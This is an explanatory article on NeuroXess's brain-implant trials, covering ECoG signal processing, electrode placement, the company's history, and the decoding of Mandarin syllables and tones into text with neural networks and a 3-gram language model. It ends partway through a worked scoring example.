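# NeuroXess's brain-implant trials: home control by thought and Mandarin speech decoded into text

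## Brain implants that read movement and speech

In May 2026 the journal Nature reported two clinical-trial results from NeuroXess, a Shanghai company that makes brain implants. In one, a 28-year-old man who had been paralysed for eight years by a spinal injury controlled home appliances by thought. In the other, a computer turned the brain activity of a 43-year-old Mandarin-speaking woman with epilepsy into Chinese text. The man's implant was built to stay in the body, while the woman had a different device that was removed after 13 days.

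Both systems are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity and turn it into commands, text or speech. Both use electrocorticography (ECoG), which records through electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain without piercing it.

### Why the cortex still carries the command

The motor cortex is a strip of brain surface whose neurons send movement commands down the spinal cord to the nerves that drive the muscles. A spinal cord injury in the neck blocks these commands, but the cortex can go on working. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the intention to move may remain encoded there even when no commands reach the limbs.

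*Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* reports recordings from the motor cortex of two men paralysed by spinal injuries in the neck. The men tried to grip with a steady force or with one that rose and fell. Although they could not carry out the grip, the neurons' firing changed with the task, and the firing patterns held information about both the timing and the size of the attempted force.

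Attempting a movement seems to give a motor decoder more information than imagining it. In *Watch, Imagine, Attempt*, Vargas-Irwin, Feldman and colleagues (2018) showed videos of a reaching arm to two people with paralysis of all four limbs, one after a stroke and one with the motor neuron disease ALS. They asked both people to watch the reach, imagine making it or attempt it. About 33% of the neurons carried information about the reach's direction during attempts, compared with roughly a quarter during watching or imagining. So "control by thought" usually means trying to move a hand that does not respond. A motor decoder has no particular access to a silent thought such as "turn on the lamp".

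According to *Altered Sensorimotor Cortical Activities During Forearm Movement in Humans*, the cortex reorganises after spinal injury, and decoding movement from scalp signals has been much less accurate in injured people than in healthy ones. Scalp signals are weak, so this is poor evidence about electrodes on the cortex, but it is a reason not to assume that a decoder developed in people who can move will work as well in people who cannot.

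The same approach can be used for speech because speaking is also movement. The lower part of the sensorimotor strip controls the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx, and each speech sound needs its own combination of their positions. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) describe a rough map, with the lips represented towards the top and the tongue spread widely below. The areas overlap so much that a patch three millimetres across can be involved in controlling several articulators, so a decoder needs the pattern across many electrodes.

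In a 2023 study by Francis Willett's group, cited by He and colleagues, one second of brain activity from a single participant was enough to identify which of 33 face and mouth movements the person was attempting with 92% accuracy, and which of 50 words with 94% accuracy. The activity was still this detailed after years of paralysis. Mandarin also uses pitch, which the larynx controls, to distinguish one word from another.

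### From electrode to output

*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the full signal chain for the Mandarin participant. Her array had 256 electrodes, each 1.3 mm across, with centres 3 mm apart. Such electrodes pick up the combined electrical activity of the many neurons beneath them, at strengths from a few hundred millionths of a volt to a few thousandths of a volt. Chips in the implant amplify the signal, which the system samples 15,000 times a second.

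Software then cleans the signal. It drops faulty channels, subtracts the average of all channels from each one to remove interference common to the whole array, and filters out the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity. A further filter keeps only high-gamma activity, the fast electrical activity between 70 and 170 Hz whose strength follows how active the nearby cortex is. The exact edges of this band are set by convention, and many groups stop at 150 Hz.

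What the decoder needs is the strength of this activity, so the software traces the height of the waves, averages it over 50 milliseconds and repeats the calculation every 10 milliseconds. It then rescales each channel as

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the new value and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that channel's mean and standard deviation in earlier recordings. Without this step a few strong channels could swamp the rest. The result, a hundred times a second, is a list of about 250 numbers, each a rough measure of how active one small patch of cortex is.

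The decoder is the trained program that maps those numbers to a movement, syllable or command. The Mandarin decoder works on one second of activity, from 300 milliseconds before a syllable begins to 700 milliseconds after, and gives a probability for every syllable and every tone, so a character can't appear until at least 700 milliseconds after its syllable starts. A cursor decoder typically outputs a direction and speed many times a second, while the user watches the screen and corrects the cursor's path.

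City News Service's *Scientist Turns Brain Signals Into Action as China's BCI Industry Grows* (2025) describes NeuroXess's general design, in which an implanted chip handles power and wireless transmission and equipment outside the body does the decoding. The last step, controlling a device, uses fairly ordinary software, and most of the difficulty lies in the earlier steps. Once someone can steer a cursor and select things with it, a lamp can be another button on the screen.

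### Training on labelled attempts

Nobody knows in advance which pattern of brain activity goes with bending a thumb, so researchers have to collect examples in which they already know what the person was trying to do. They usually get these examples by telling the person what to attempt.

*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* has a clear case. A woman with a spinal injury high in the neck saw a letter on a screen, such as T for thumb, and immediately tried to flex that finger. Nothing moved. Electrodes recorded the activity of about 96 neurons in a typical session, and each attempt gave the researchers one pattern with one label. They fitted a simple classifier to these pairs, then ran it live so that she saw its guess after each new attempt. (Her electrodes were in the parietal cortex, which helps plan grasping, and not in the motor cortex. The procedure is the same.)

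The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the person follows instructions. When someone speaks aloud, a microphone records what they said and when. Qian and colleagues used these recordings to correct labels where the Mandarin participant had mispronounced a syllable, but labels can't be checked this way for a person who cannot speak.

Training also takes a lot of repetition. The Mandarin decoder correctly identified 20.4% of syllables after training on five examples of each, and 55.6% after training on 20. Most of this work has to be repeated for each new patient, because the arrangement of the cortex and the position of the electrodes differ slightly from person to person. He and colleagues consider this need for individual calibration one of the main obstacles to clinical use.

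### In the cortex, on it, or above the dura

The dura is the tough membrane around the brain. Electrodes can pierce the cortex, lie on its surface beneath the dura (subdural), or lie on top of the dura (epidural).

Piercing electrodes get close enough to record individual neurons. The arrays in the Willett study were 3.2 mm square with 64 electrodes each, and doubling the number of electrodes nearly halved the error rate. But piercing electrodes also damage tissue. *Minimal Tissue Reaction after Chronic Subdural Electrode Implantation* describes how fine needles disrupt the barrier between blood and brain and cause inflammation, which gradually reduces the number of neurons near the electrodes and degrades the signal. This decline does not always prevent decoding. He and colleagues cite speech decoding with piercing electrodes that kept working for more than eight months, with new training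 data added during that time.

A subdural electrode averages the activity of the neurons around it. *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation* estimates its reach at roughly 0.5 to 5 mm. It can't pick out single neurons, but a grid of these electrodes can cover a larger area. If the Mandarin participant's 256 electrodes formed a square grid, they spanned about 20 square centimetres, some 200 times the area of one Willett array. This coverage is an advantage for decoding speech, which involves a wide stretch of cortex.

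In Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025), NeuroXess's founder, Tao Hu, said that the approach of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, "can cause damage to brain tissue" and that surface electrodes avoid this. That is a fair point, but implanting a surface grid is still a serious operation because surgeons must remove a piece of skull and, for a subdural grid, cut open the dura. Xu and colleagues point out that terms like "semi-invasive" describe whether a device enters brain tissue, and that a subdural grid generally needs a larger opening in the skull than thin depth electrodes, which do enter the tissue. They also cite a long-term subdural study in which the signal weakened over time.

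Epidural electrodes leave the dura closed, which makes surgery easier and safer, but the membrane then sits between the electrodes and the brain. Studies disagree on how much this affects the signal. *Chronic subdural electrocorticography in nonhuman primates by an implantable wireless device* reports clearly lower signal power from epidural electrodes than from subdural ones, a particular problem for high-gamma activity. *Signal quality of simultaneously recorded endovascular, subdural and epidural signals are comparable* found no significant loss in signal-to-noise ratio. Differences between the arrays may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the gap widened at high frequencies and with densely packed electrodes, so a coarse epidural grid might lose much less signal than a fine one.

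Epidural signals are good enough for some purposes. Xu and colleagues list one epidural system that recorded stably for nearly a year, although one of its two implants was removed because of infection. The hand-function implant that China approved in March 2026 also records from above the dura, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026).

The Mandarin participant's array lay directly on the cortex, so it was subdural. It is less clear where the spinal-injury participant's electrodes sat. The Shanghai newspaper reporter 郜 (2025), in *国内首款全无线脑机接口“上海造”，让瘫痪患者实现意念操控*, describes them as flexible cortical electrodes that do not enter the brain, so they could be on either side of the dura. It is also unclear which placement is safest over many years. Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence and found it too limited to call any type of implant generally safe, because the patient groups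 were small and sometimes overlapped, and long-term follow-up was incomplete.

### What a language model adds

Decoders that produce text often finish with a language model, a program that estimates which words or characters are likely to follow one another. It may be a large neural network or a simple count of short sequences. The Mandarin study used a simple one, a 3-gram model, which judges each character by the two before it. In a typical arrangement the system looks for the sentence with the highest total, over all its characters, of

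$$\log P(\text{character} \mid \text{brain signal}) + \lambda \log P(\text{character} \mid \text{previous two})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the language model gets.

Context helps in decoding Chinese because many characters share a pronunciation. The syllable *jiā*, spoken with a high level tone, can stand for more than 20 characters, including 家 (family), 加 (plus) and 佳 (good). The commands to the mouth are the same for all of them, so only context can distinguish them. Context can also correct some decoding errors. In the Mandarin study, the language model raised the character accuracy rate (the share of characters decoded correctly) from 61.5% to 73.1%, while output slowed from 56.7 to 49.7 characters per minute.

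A language model cannot add information about what the person meant to say. It favours common wording, so when the brain signal for an unusual name is weak, it will probably replace the name with a common word that reads fluently but is wrong. The model also has less information for catching errors in Mandarin than in English. Qian and colleagues note that a Mandarin character has only one to four speech sounds, and one wrong sound readily produces another valid syllable. In a long English word, the remaining sounds would often reveal the error.

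Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the system's vocabulary. Willett's participant had a word error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing the vocabulary and language model behind it. He and colleagues also worry that the more of a sentence the model supplies, the harder it is to establish who said it.

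### Aloud, attempted and silent

Overt speech is speaking aloud. Attempted speech is trying to speak when the muscles fail, and covert speech is articulating silently. Imagined speech, which He and colleagues treat as a separate category, is calling words to mind without trying to articulate them.

The people who most need a speech BCI cannot speak aloud, so it matters how much accuracy a decoder loses when speech is silent. The loss may be small if the person is still trying to speak. Without a language model, the Willett decoder got 19.7% of speech sounds wrong when its participant vocalised and 20.9% when the participant mouthed the words silently. Imagined speech is harder to decode. High-gamma activity still rises in the sensorimotor cortex, but more weakly and at fewer sites. In the auditory cortex, it rises when people speak aloud and falls when they only imagine speaking, presumably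 because there is no voice to hear.

The Mandarin participant could hear herself as she read aloud. Her array extended over the temporal lobe, where Qian and colleagues saw activity that may have come from listening to her own voice. The electrodes over the brain's mouth area were highly important to the decoding, which suggests that hearing was not the main source of the result. Even so, the result came from someone who could already talk.

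She was available because of her epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brain for a week or two to find where seizures start, and patients can volunteer for experiments during that time. These recordings are valuable but short, and the temporary electrode grids carry risks. *Epidural electrocorticography for monitoring of arousal in locked-in state* cites a series in which 24 of 187 patients developed an infection, and complications were more common when the grid had over 60 electrodes or stayed in for more than ten days.

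A permanent implant has to carry or receive power, send its data out without leaving an open wound, and keep working as the signal drifts. The evidence that surface electrodes can do this is encouraging but narrow. He and colleagues cite one person with ALS who controlled devices at about 91% accuracy for three months without recalibration, but with only six spoken commands, whereas the Mandarin decoder had to distinguish 394 syllables. The spinal-injury participant's device, which has a battery under the skin of the chest, is permanent. Doctors removed the Mandarin participant's device once they had located the source of her seizures, which surgeons then cut out.

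## 2021 to early 2025: first trials in people with epilepsy

Tao Hu, who publishes in English as Tiger H. Tao, founded NeuroXess in 2021. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Boston University and returned to China in 2014 to work on sensors at the state-run Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology. City News Service traces the company to 2019, when Tao surveyed development needs in his home province of Jiangxi and realised that few Chinese firms were working on implanted brain-computer interfaces. He remained the institute's deputy director until the end of 2024, so he held senior posts at both for about three years.

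Accounts of NeuroXess's founding differ a little. Pandaily's *Chinese BCI Startup NeuroXess Secures Round-A Financing* dates it to November 2021. *Chinese Startup NeuroXess Releases Medical-grade Brain–computer Interface* (Lin and Wan, 2022) dates it to January 2022 and calls the chief executive, Peng Lei, the founder and Tao a co-founder. The company announced its first funding that January, which may explain the later date.

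That funding came to 97 million yuan, about $15 million. The main investors were Sequoia Capital China and Shanda Group, the investment company of Chen Tianqiao. Chen also founded the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, which funds brain research. Sun (2025) names the institute as a backer of NeuroXess. In December 2022, Zhongping Capital led a larger round of several hundred million yuan.

In a press release from NeuroXess (2025), Tao recalled that venture capitalists lost interest when they heard that a product might take more than ten years. One investor then put in 30 million yuan after an hour-long video call and offered to wait 20 or 30 years. Tao did not name the investor, but it may have been Shanda, which Lin and Wan report was the only investor in the first round.

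### Thin film on the cortex

Tao's work with Huashan Hospital, a teaching hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai, began before the company existed. In 2019 he and several of the hospital's neurosurgeons published *Silk‐Enabled Conformal Multifunctional Bioelectronics for Investigation of Spatiotemporal Epileptiform Activities* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on flexible electronics for studying epileptic activity. Two of those surgeons, Mao Ying and Chen Liang, later led the first motor participant's trial.

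Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest technical case for the surface approach in *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*. They argue that scalp electrodes pick up weak signals, that electrodes that pierce the brain damage it, and that ordinary clinical surface grids have widely spaced contacts and are bulky enough to need a larger opening in the skull.

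Zhou and colleagues' alternative is a plastic film about 20 micrometres thick with gold contacts inside it. The recording area is a mesh, so it can follow the curve of the brain. It holds 256 contacts in a square about two centimetres across, or 64 per square centimetre, where a standard clinical grid has roughly one. (This is a much denser array than the Mandarin participant's, which had the same number of contacts spread over a far wider area.)

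NeuroXess was initially open to placing electrodes below the brain's surface as well as on it. Its 2022 product line included flexible electrodes for deeper layers, and Tao said that year that a "real" BCI would need a direct connection with neurons. By January 2025, he was saying that no approach was superior and that the choice depended on the use.

City News Service says animal studies in 2023 showed real-time movement decoding and game control. Zhou and colleagues report one long animal experiment in detail but do not give its dates. They implanted an array in a Labrador and compared the leg movements the decoder predicted with those a motion sensor recorded. Over 203 days, the correlation for position (1 would be a perfect match) was between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on direction. About 5% of the electrodes stopped working. Afterwards, the tissue under the array showed no loss of neurons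 compared with the same spot on the other side of the brain.

The dog's data also gave some support for a small, dense array. Accuracy rose with electrode density, though with diminishing gains, and fell only gradually as the researchers left out the outer contacts until only a six-by-six patch remained. These results come from one healthy animal that was actually moving its leg.

### Borrowing the time of epilepsy patients

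An experimental brain implant is hard to justify in a person who has no medical need for brain surgery. Epilepsy patients like the Mandarin participant already need surgery. Their surgeons have to find the source of the seizures and also the neighbouring tissue that controls movement or speech, so that they can avoid cutting it. BCI researchers need to locate much the same movement and speech tissue.

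Researchers have long relied on this overlap. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* reports that epilepsy patients were the first people shown to move a cursor up and down by deliberately changing the signals from their sensorimotor cortex. According to He and colleagues, speech decoding began the same way, with electrodes designed for seizure monitoring.

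In *Temporal responses in sensorimotor cortex during hand movements*, eight patients in Utrecht had clinical grids for their epilepsy and agreed to have an extra, denser grid implanted purely for research. In Shanghai, by contrast, surgeons implanted NeuroXess's array in the first motor participant for clinical reasons, to monitor her lesion and protect the brain functions involved in movement, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *BMI technology makes breakthrough in simultaneously decoding language and movement* (2025).

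Zhou and colleagues describe recruiting two groups of patients for their human tests at Huashan. One group had to be awake while surgeons removed a tumour near the motor cortex, and the other was being monitored for epilepsy before an operation. The researchers took only patients who already needed the procedure and had given written consent.

This arrangement limits how long a trial can last, because after days or weeks the surgeons know where to cut and have no medical reason to leave the electrodes in. The illness also determines which part of the brain the array can cover. Because most of these patients can move, it is unclear whether the same decoder would work in someone who has been paralyzed for years.

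There is some evidence that it might. *An Electrocorticographic Brain Interface in an Individual with Tetraplegia* reports a test of electrodes on the brain's surface in a person who had suffered a functionally complete spinal cord injury at the neck seven years earlier. When the participant tried to move an arm or hand, the pattern of activity across the cortex was still broadly normal, and the participant learned to steer a cursor in two and then three dimensions. The test involved one person, but it is the most relevant comparison for NeuroXess's later work.

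### The first motor participant

In August 2024 Mao and Chen's team implanted a 256-channel NeuroXess array in a 21-year-old woman with epilepsy. She had what Xinhua calls a "space-occupying lesion", a mass that is often a tumour, in the motor area of her brain. According to *我国脑机接口临床试验迎重大突破* (Haixia Dushi Bao, 2025), the company's electrodes sit on the surface of the cortex under the dura, so this was a subdural implant.

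The decoder was a neural network that used high-gamma activity, here 70 to 150 Hz. NeuroXess said that the system mapped the functional areas of her cortex within minutes of the surgery and ran with a delay of less than 60 milliseconds, but did not say where that delay starts and stops. Zhou and colleagues calculated signal strength over 100-millisecond blocks in their tests. If her decoder did the same, the 60 milliseconds can only be the processing time after each block arrived, and would exclude the time she took to form an intention.

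Within 48 hours of the operation she was playing table tennis and Snake on a computer through the implant. After two weeks of training she could control smart-home devices, a wheelchair and phone apps, including WeChat for messaging and Taobao for shopping. She did this through XessOS, the company's software for operating devices from brain signals.

NeuroXess's first reported case of home control came from a woman with an epilepsy implant, more than a year before the spinal-injury participant received his implant. The report shows that signals from a person's cortex could control a household device. The accounts from January 2025 give no success rate or selection speed for any of these tasks, so how well it worked is unknown. The demonstration was probably also supervised. Patients had to wear headgear connected to the equipment by power and data cables, according to Sixth Tone's *In Shanghai,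 Brain Implants Turn Thought Into Speech and Movement* (2025).

It is also unclear how well she could use her hands. Xinhua says that she played "without any physical movement", and Haixia Dushi Bao says that she did not need to use her hands, but neither says whether she could have picked up a controller. Haixia Dushi Bao calls the study a trial for people with movement disorders but never describes a disability of hers, and none of the January accounts says that she was paralysed.

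The stated purpose of the implant, however, was to protect her movement functions, so her surgeons presumably thought she had some. She could probably still move, perhaps with some weakness from the lesion, but nobody has published an examination that would show whether she could. Until someone does, her result is poor evidence about people who cannot move.

Sources differ on two details of her case. Wei (2025), in *Brain-computer interface gives hope to paralyzed people*, puts the operation in July 2024 and the implant in the superior parietal cortex, a region further back that helps guide reaching. The operation was almost certainly in August, the month that Xinhua and the company both gave within half a year of the surgery. China Daily, which published Wei's article, had also printed August a few months before that article.

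The array was probably on the motor cortex, since most accounts put the lesion in the motor area and say that the array was there to monitor it. But the array need not have sat exactly over the lesion, and a wide enough array could reach from the motor cortex into the parietal lobe. There is no published image of where her electrodes lay, so Wei's version could be partly right.

### Measurements from a later patient

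The human results in Zhou and colleagues' paper seem to come from people other than her, although they also include Snake, table tennis, a wheelchair and smart-home control.

The paper's main participant had an array on the right side of the brain and practised for 19.87 hours over 12 days. That matches a 19-year-old with right frontal lobe epilepsy whose case the company publicised in April 2025. Global Times' *Teen epilepsy patient plays games via brain-computer interface implant* (2025) reports that he trained for nearly 20 hours, and that surgeons then removed the source of his seizures without harming his movement. In the paper, the two games come from a different test, done during awake surgery. The patient in that test played with a joystick for seven minutes to train the decoder before the researchers disconnected it. They classed this as decoding movement rather than imagined movement,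 so the patient's hand may well have kept moving.

The 19-year-old's figures are still the best guide to what the company's short-term implants could do. For the first six days software helped to guide his cursor. From the seventh he controlled it alone, by imagining movement, after about 30 minutes of calibration each time. The researchers scored him in bits per second, a measure that combines speed, accuracy and the number of possible targets:

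$$\text{bit rate} = \frac{\log_2 N \times \max(S - F,\ 0)}{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of targets on the screen, $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of successful and failed attempts, and $T$ is the total time in seconds. Each failure cancels a success, so guessing quickly does not raise the score.

His best score was 1.13 bits per second with eight targets and 4.15 with a grid of 255. The second figure looks almost four times as good, but most of the gap comes from the number of targets, because each correct choice counts for three bits in the first task and about eight in the second. In terms of speed, he went from one net correct selection every 2.7 seconds to one every 1.9. (The Yicai journalist Qian (2025), in *Chinese BCI Firm BrainXBot Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control of Black Myth*, gives 4.07 for the same patient. BrainXBot is another English name for NeuroXess.)

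Zhou and colleagues declared no conflict of interest, but Tao is one of the paper's senior authors and NeuroXess is among its listed affiliations.

### The announcement of January 2025

NeuroXess announced the first motor participant's result on 2 January 2025, about four months after her operation, along with a new result from the Mandarin participant. Another Huashan team, led by the neurosurgeon Wu Jinsong, had implanted a 256-channel array in that participant in December 2024, and within days the decoder reached 71% accuracy on 142 common syllables.

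Language and movement were decoded in two different women, whose arrays were implanted over different parts of the brain in operations four months apart. Much of the publicity blurred the two cases. The Shanghai science commission's headline, for example, refers to "simultaneously decoding language and movement".

The demonstration that attracted the most attention was a company video of robotic hands grasping an apple and a pear and signing a new year greeting. The press release attributes the robotic hand to the speech trial, although the video looks like the movement result. Software turned the Mandarin participant's decoded speech into commands for the hand, so the system did not have to work out how she wanted to move a hand. The same patient also made a digital avatar speak and exchanged words with an AI chatbot, which the company promoted as the world's first conversation between a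 mind and a large AI model.

The release also describes the woman who sent the greeting, the Mandarin participant, as "unable to move or speak", but she could speak and trained her decoder by reading aloud. The company's loose wording is another reason not to infer from phrases about helping patients with "motor deficits" that the first motor participant had a disability.

Shanghai Information Office's *BCI technology helps users with mobility and language challenges* (2025) reports that the team disconnected both women after a one-month trial to verify the technology, and that both were recovering well. NeuroXess planned to begin long-term trials with a wireless implant in 2025. In *Chinese BCI Startup NeuroXess Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control of Smart Devices* (Qian, 2025), Tao told Yicai that human trials were already the most expensive part of the company's research and that he hoped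 for a faster route to approval.

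## December 2024 to November 2025: turning spoken Mandarin into text

In January 2025, NeuroXess announced that the Mandarin participant's result was 71% accuracy on 142 common syllables, but gave few other details. Qian and colleagues published the full study in *Science Advances* on 5 November 2025. By then the list had grown to 394 syllables, with almost the same accuracy. The system also turned whole sentences into text while the participant read them aloud.

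NeuroXess made the implant, and Wexler reports in *BCI technology may give voice to Mandarin speakers with paralysis* that several of the scientists who led the study work for the company. Their paper is still a much better source than the January publicity, because it describes the method in enough detail to show where most of the numbers come from.

### Few syllables, many characters

Nearly every Chinese character stands for one spoken syllable. Mandarin has few distinct syllables; Qian and colleagues count about 418 base ones, such as *ma* and *jia*. English has a similar number of vowels and consonants but combines them in many more ways, including clusters like the *str* in "street", which Mandarin lacks.

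Mandarin has four tones, patterns of pitch that change a syllable's meaning. Counting tones raises the number of distinct syllables from 418 to 1,298, as some syllables don't occur in all four. Those 1,298 tonal syllables represent about 3,500 common characters, and some 13,000 characters overall. By simple division, a decoder that identifies the syllable but not the tone has to choose among about eight common characters. Identifying the tone as well narrows the choice to two or three.

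Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, describe converting toneless syllables into characters as two one-to-many steps. The toneless syllable *fang* can be *fāng*, *fáng*, *fǎng* or *fàng*, and *fáng* can then be 房 (room) or 防 (guard against). Only context can show which character is meant, as with the many characters pronounced *jiā*. In English, a sequence of speech sounds usually matches one word or a few.

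Mandarin's small stock of syllables also has an advantage. *中文失语患者有望重获“新声”* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) contrasts the roughly 20,000 common words of English with the 400 or so syllables and four tones of everyday Mandarin. A decoder that could recognise every syllable and tone could in principle produce any character without word-by-word training.

### Why the team decoded whole syllables

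Most English speech decoders identify phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and assemble them into words. Qian and colleagues decided against this approach for Mandarin because its syllables are so short that a wrong phoneme easily goes unnoticed.

Errors also accumulate across phonemes. If a syllable has three phonemes and a decoder gets each one right 89% of the time, independently, it will get the whole syllable right only about 70% of the time. That is roughly the rate the team reached by decoding the syllable as a single unit.

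People's Daily gives two further reasons. A syllable lasts longer than a phoneme and has a more stable pattern in the brain, and decoding it directly avoids the extra step of joining its parts together.

Decoding whole syllables requires more training data, because each of the 394 syllables needs its own examples, whereas every *m* can help train a phoneme decoder. A syllable decoder also cannot output a syllable missing from its list. Yuan and colleagues instead decoded the opening consonant and the rest of each syllable separately, which allowed for syllables that never appeared in training. Qian and colleagues' argument for decoding whole syllables is sensible, but they don't report testing it against a phoneme decoder trained on the same recordings.

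### Nine hours of reading aloud

The participant's epilepsy came from a tumour involving the language area of her brain, according to Pandaily's *Mandarin Chinese Decoded from Brain Signals* (2025), although Wexler reports that her speech was unaffected. Her 256-electrode array covered the lower part of the sensorimotor strip, parts of the temporal lobe and a small piece of the frontal lobe's speech area.

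Before surgery, the team used functional MRI to find the brain areas that were active when she opened her jaw, curled her tongue, pushed out her lips or voiced the sound *yi*. The electrodes that contributed most to the decoding were mostly over those areas.

She had little schooling and could not read pinyin, the system for spelling Mandarin in Roman letters, so the researchers looked for one common character for each syllable that she could read confidently. If she knew none, they played a recording for her to repeat. This process reduced the list from 418 syllables to 394, including two idiosyncratic pronunciations spelled "king" and "len" in the paper.

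Pandaily, which follows the company's account, reports that those 394 syllables cover over 98% of daily speech. That is plausible, since the missing syllables were rare. But the character-reading task used only one character, and therefore one tone, for each syllable. It covered at most 394 of the 1,298 tonal syllables, or about 30%, so "full-spectrum" in the paper's title is accurate only if tones are ignored.

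The implant stayed in for 13 days, and the team recorded on 11 of them. Each character appeared on a screen and she read it aloud three times at her own pace, about 30 characters a minute. Speech-recognition software turned the character green when she pronounced it correctly. She read 130 of the syllables 60 times each between days 3 and 7, and the other 264 syllables 30 times each between days 8 and 11. Those 15,720 readings would take 8.6 hours at her pace, and the team reports about nine hours of data.

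She also read sentences of 2 to 11 characters, pausing deliberately. The team first trained its networks on the single characters, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on the smaller set of sentence recordings. This only works if the brain produces a syllable in a sentence in much the same way as it produces the syllable alone. Her pauses made that more likely, but the study didn't test the decoder on fluent speech, in which neighbouring syllables run into each other.

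### Two networks for one second of activity

Once the signal is clean, the system has to find the moment a syllable begins, a step known as onset detection. In the live test, it used a microphone and marked an onset when the power of her voice rose above 1.6 times the average.

It then cut out the one second of brain activity around that onset, giving a block of 100 time steps by about 250 channels, or roughly 25,000 numbers for each character. The window includes the 300 milliseconds before the onset, which are useful because the cortex sends commands before the muscles produce sound.

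Two neural networks process the same block in parallel, one for the 394 syllables and the other for the four tones. Both are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are designed for sequences and update an internal memory at each time step. During training, an LSTM learns how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to add. This suits speech because the order of movements matters. For example, the lips might close early in the second and the tongue might rise later.

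Each network has four LSTM layers, with each layer's output feeding into the next. The layers process the second of data both forwards and backwards, which is possible only because the system waits until it has the whole second. The network makes a prediction at every time step and averages these predictions.

The four-layer LSTM was more accurate on the syllable task than the two other designs the team tested. One added convolutional layers, which pick out short local patterns. The other was a vision transformer, an image-recognition design that treated the block of brain activity as a picture. The overall plan was less new, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already separated onset, syllable and tone in *A brain-to-text framework for decoding natural tonal sentences*. Several people worked on both studies.

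### How often the networks were right

The syllable network had a median accuracy of 71.2% over the 394 syllables, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. The team calculated this offline, using recordings after the sessions. They split all the readings at random into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. Many of the mistakes were confusions between syllables that sound alike.

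Accuracy rose with the amount of training data. It was 20.4% with five readings of each syllable, 55.6% with 20, and 71.2% with the full set of 30 to 60. The gains had slowed but not clearly stopped, so a person with a permanent implant and months of practice might do better. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team increased the number of syllables from 50 to 350. This helps with decoding Mandarin, which has a short, fixed set of syllables.

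The 71.2% figure may be a little high. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a decoder can score well without reading the intended content if it is tested on samples recorded close in time to its training samples. Such recordings resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language. The Mandarin participant read each character three times in a row, about two seconds apart, so a random split would often have put one of those readings in the test data and the other two in the training data.

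The schedule may also have helped, because she read most of one list in the first week and the other list in the second. Anything in the signal that differed between days would therefore also have narrowed down the syllable. The review cites a study of scalp recordings in which a decoder choosing among five imagined words was right 45.5% of the time when the words came in blocks, but did no better than chance when the order was random.

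An effect that large is unlikely here, because Qian and colleagues found little drift in the signal from day to day, and their decoder worked live on the final day after training on earlier days. But a test that held out whole days for all 394 syllables would give a more trustworthy figure.

### Tone is the weaker half

The tone network was right 69.1% of the time. The paper's chance level is 25%, but the four tones were not equally common in the training data, so always choosing the most common one would have scored somewhat higher than that.

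Qian and colleagues were working with an array in the wrong place for tone. The electrodes did not fully cover the part of the motor cortex that controls the larynx, because the surgeons had positioned them for her epilepsy. The electrodes that responded differently to different tones were less prominent than the researchers had expected. They conclude that enough information about tone was available anyway. (In 2026 a Shanghai team that included several of the same researchers gave another patient a second implant specifically for tone, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026).)

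Part of the score may instead have come from recognising syllables. In the character-reading task each syllable always had the same tone, so a network that recognised *jia* could have learned which tone went with it without detecting pitch. To rule this out, the team would have to test the tone network on syllables that were not in its training data, or on the same syllable in several tones.

Her voice may also have affected the recording directly. *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts* describes how brain recordings made during speech can pick up a trace of the speaker's pitch at the same high-gamma frequencies that decoders use. Pitch distinguishes Mandarin's tones. The team's filter stopped at 170 Hz, and women's voices are often higher than that, so the contamination may have been small. But a low tone could still have fallen inside the band, and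 the team's methods do not include a check for this. Someone who cannot speak would not produce this trace.

### One character, from signal to text

To get the right sound, the system needs both the syllable and the tone. If the two kinds of error were independent, this would happen about half the time:

$$0.712 \times 0.691 \approx 0.49$$

The syllable and tone errors were probably not independent. A second of weak signal would tend to spoil both predictions, and the fixed pairing of syllable and tone in the training data would link the errors further. Based on the two accuracies alone, the share of predictions with both syllable and tone correct could be anywhere from 40%, if the errors never coincided, to 69%, if every syllable error came with a tone error.

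The system then converts the sound into a character by looking up the possible characters in a dictionary and scoring them with the 3-gram language model.

Suppose the participant reads 我想回家, "I want to go home", and the system has reached the last character, 家 (*jiā*). The sentence and all the numbers here are invented, to show the method. The syllable network slightly prefers the wrong answer, giving *xia* a probability of 0.45 and *jia* 0.35. The tone network gives the first tone 0.60 and the fourth tone 0.30. Multiplying the two gives a neural score for each sound, and the language model adds the probability of each character after 想回, "want to return":

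| Candidate | Neural score | Probability from context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 虾 *xiā* (shrimp) | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 家 *jiā* (home) | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| 加 *jiā* (add) | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
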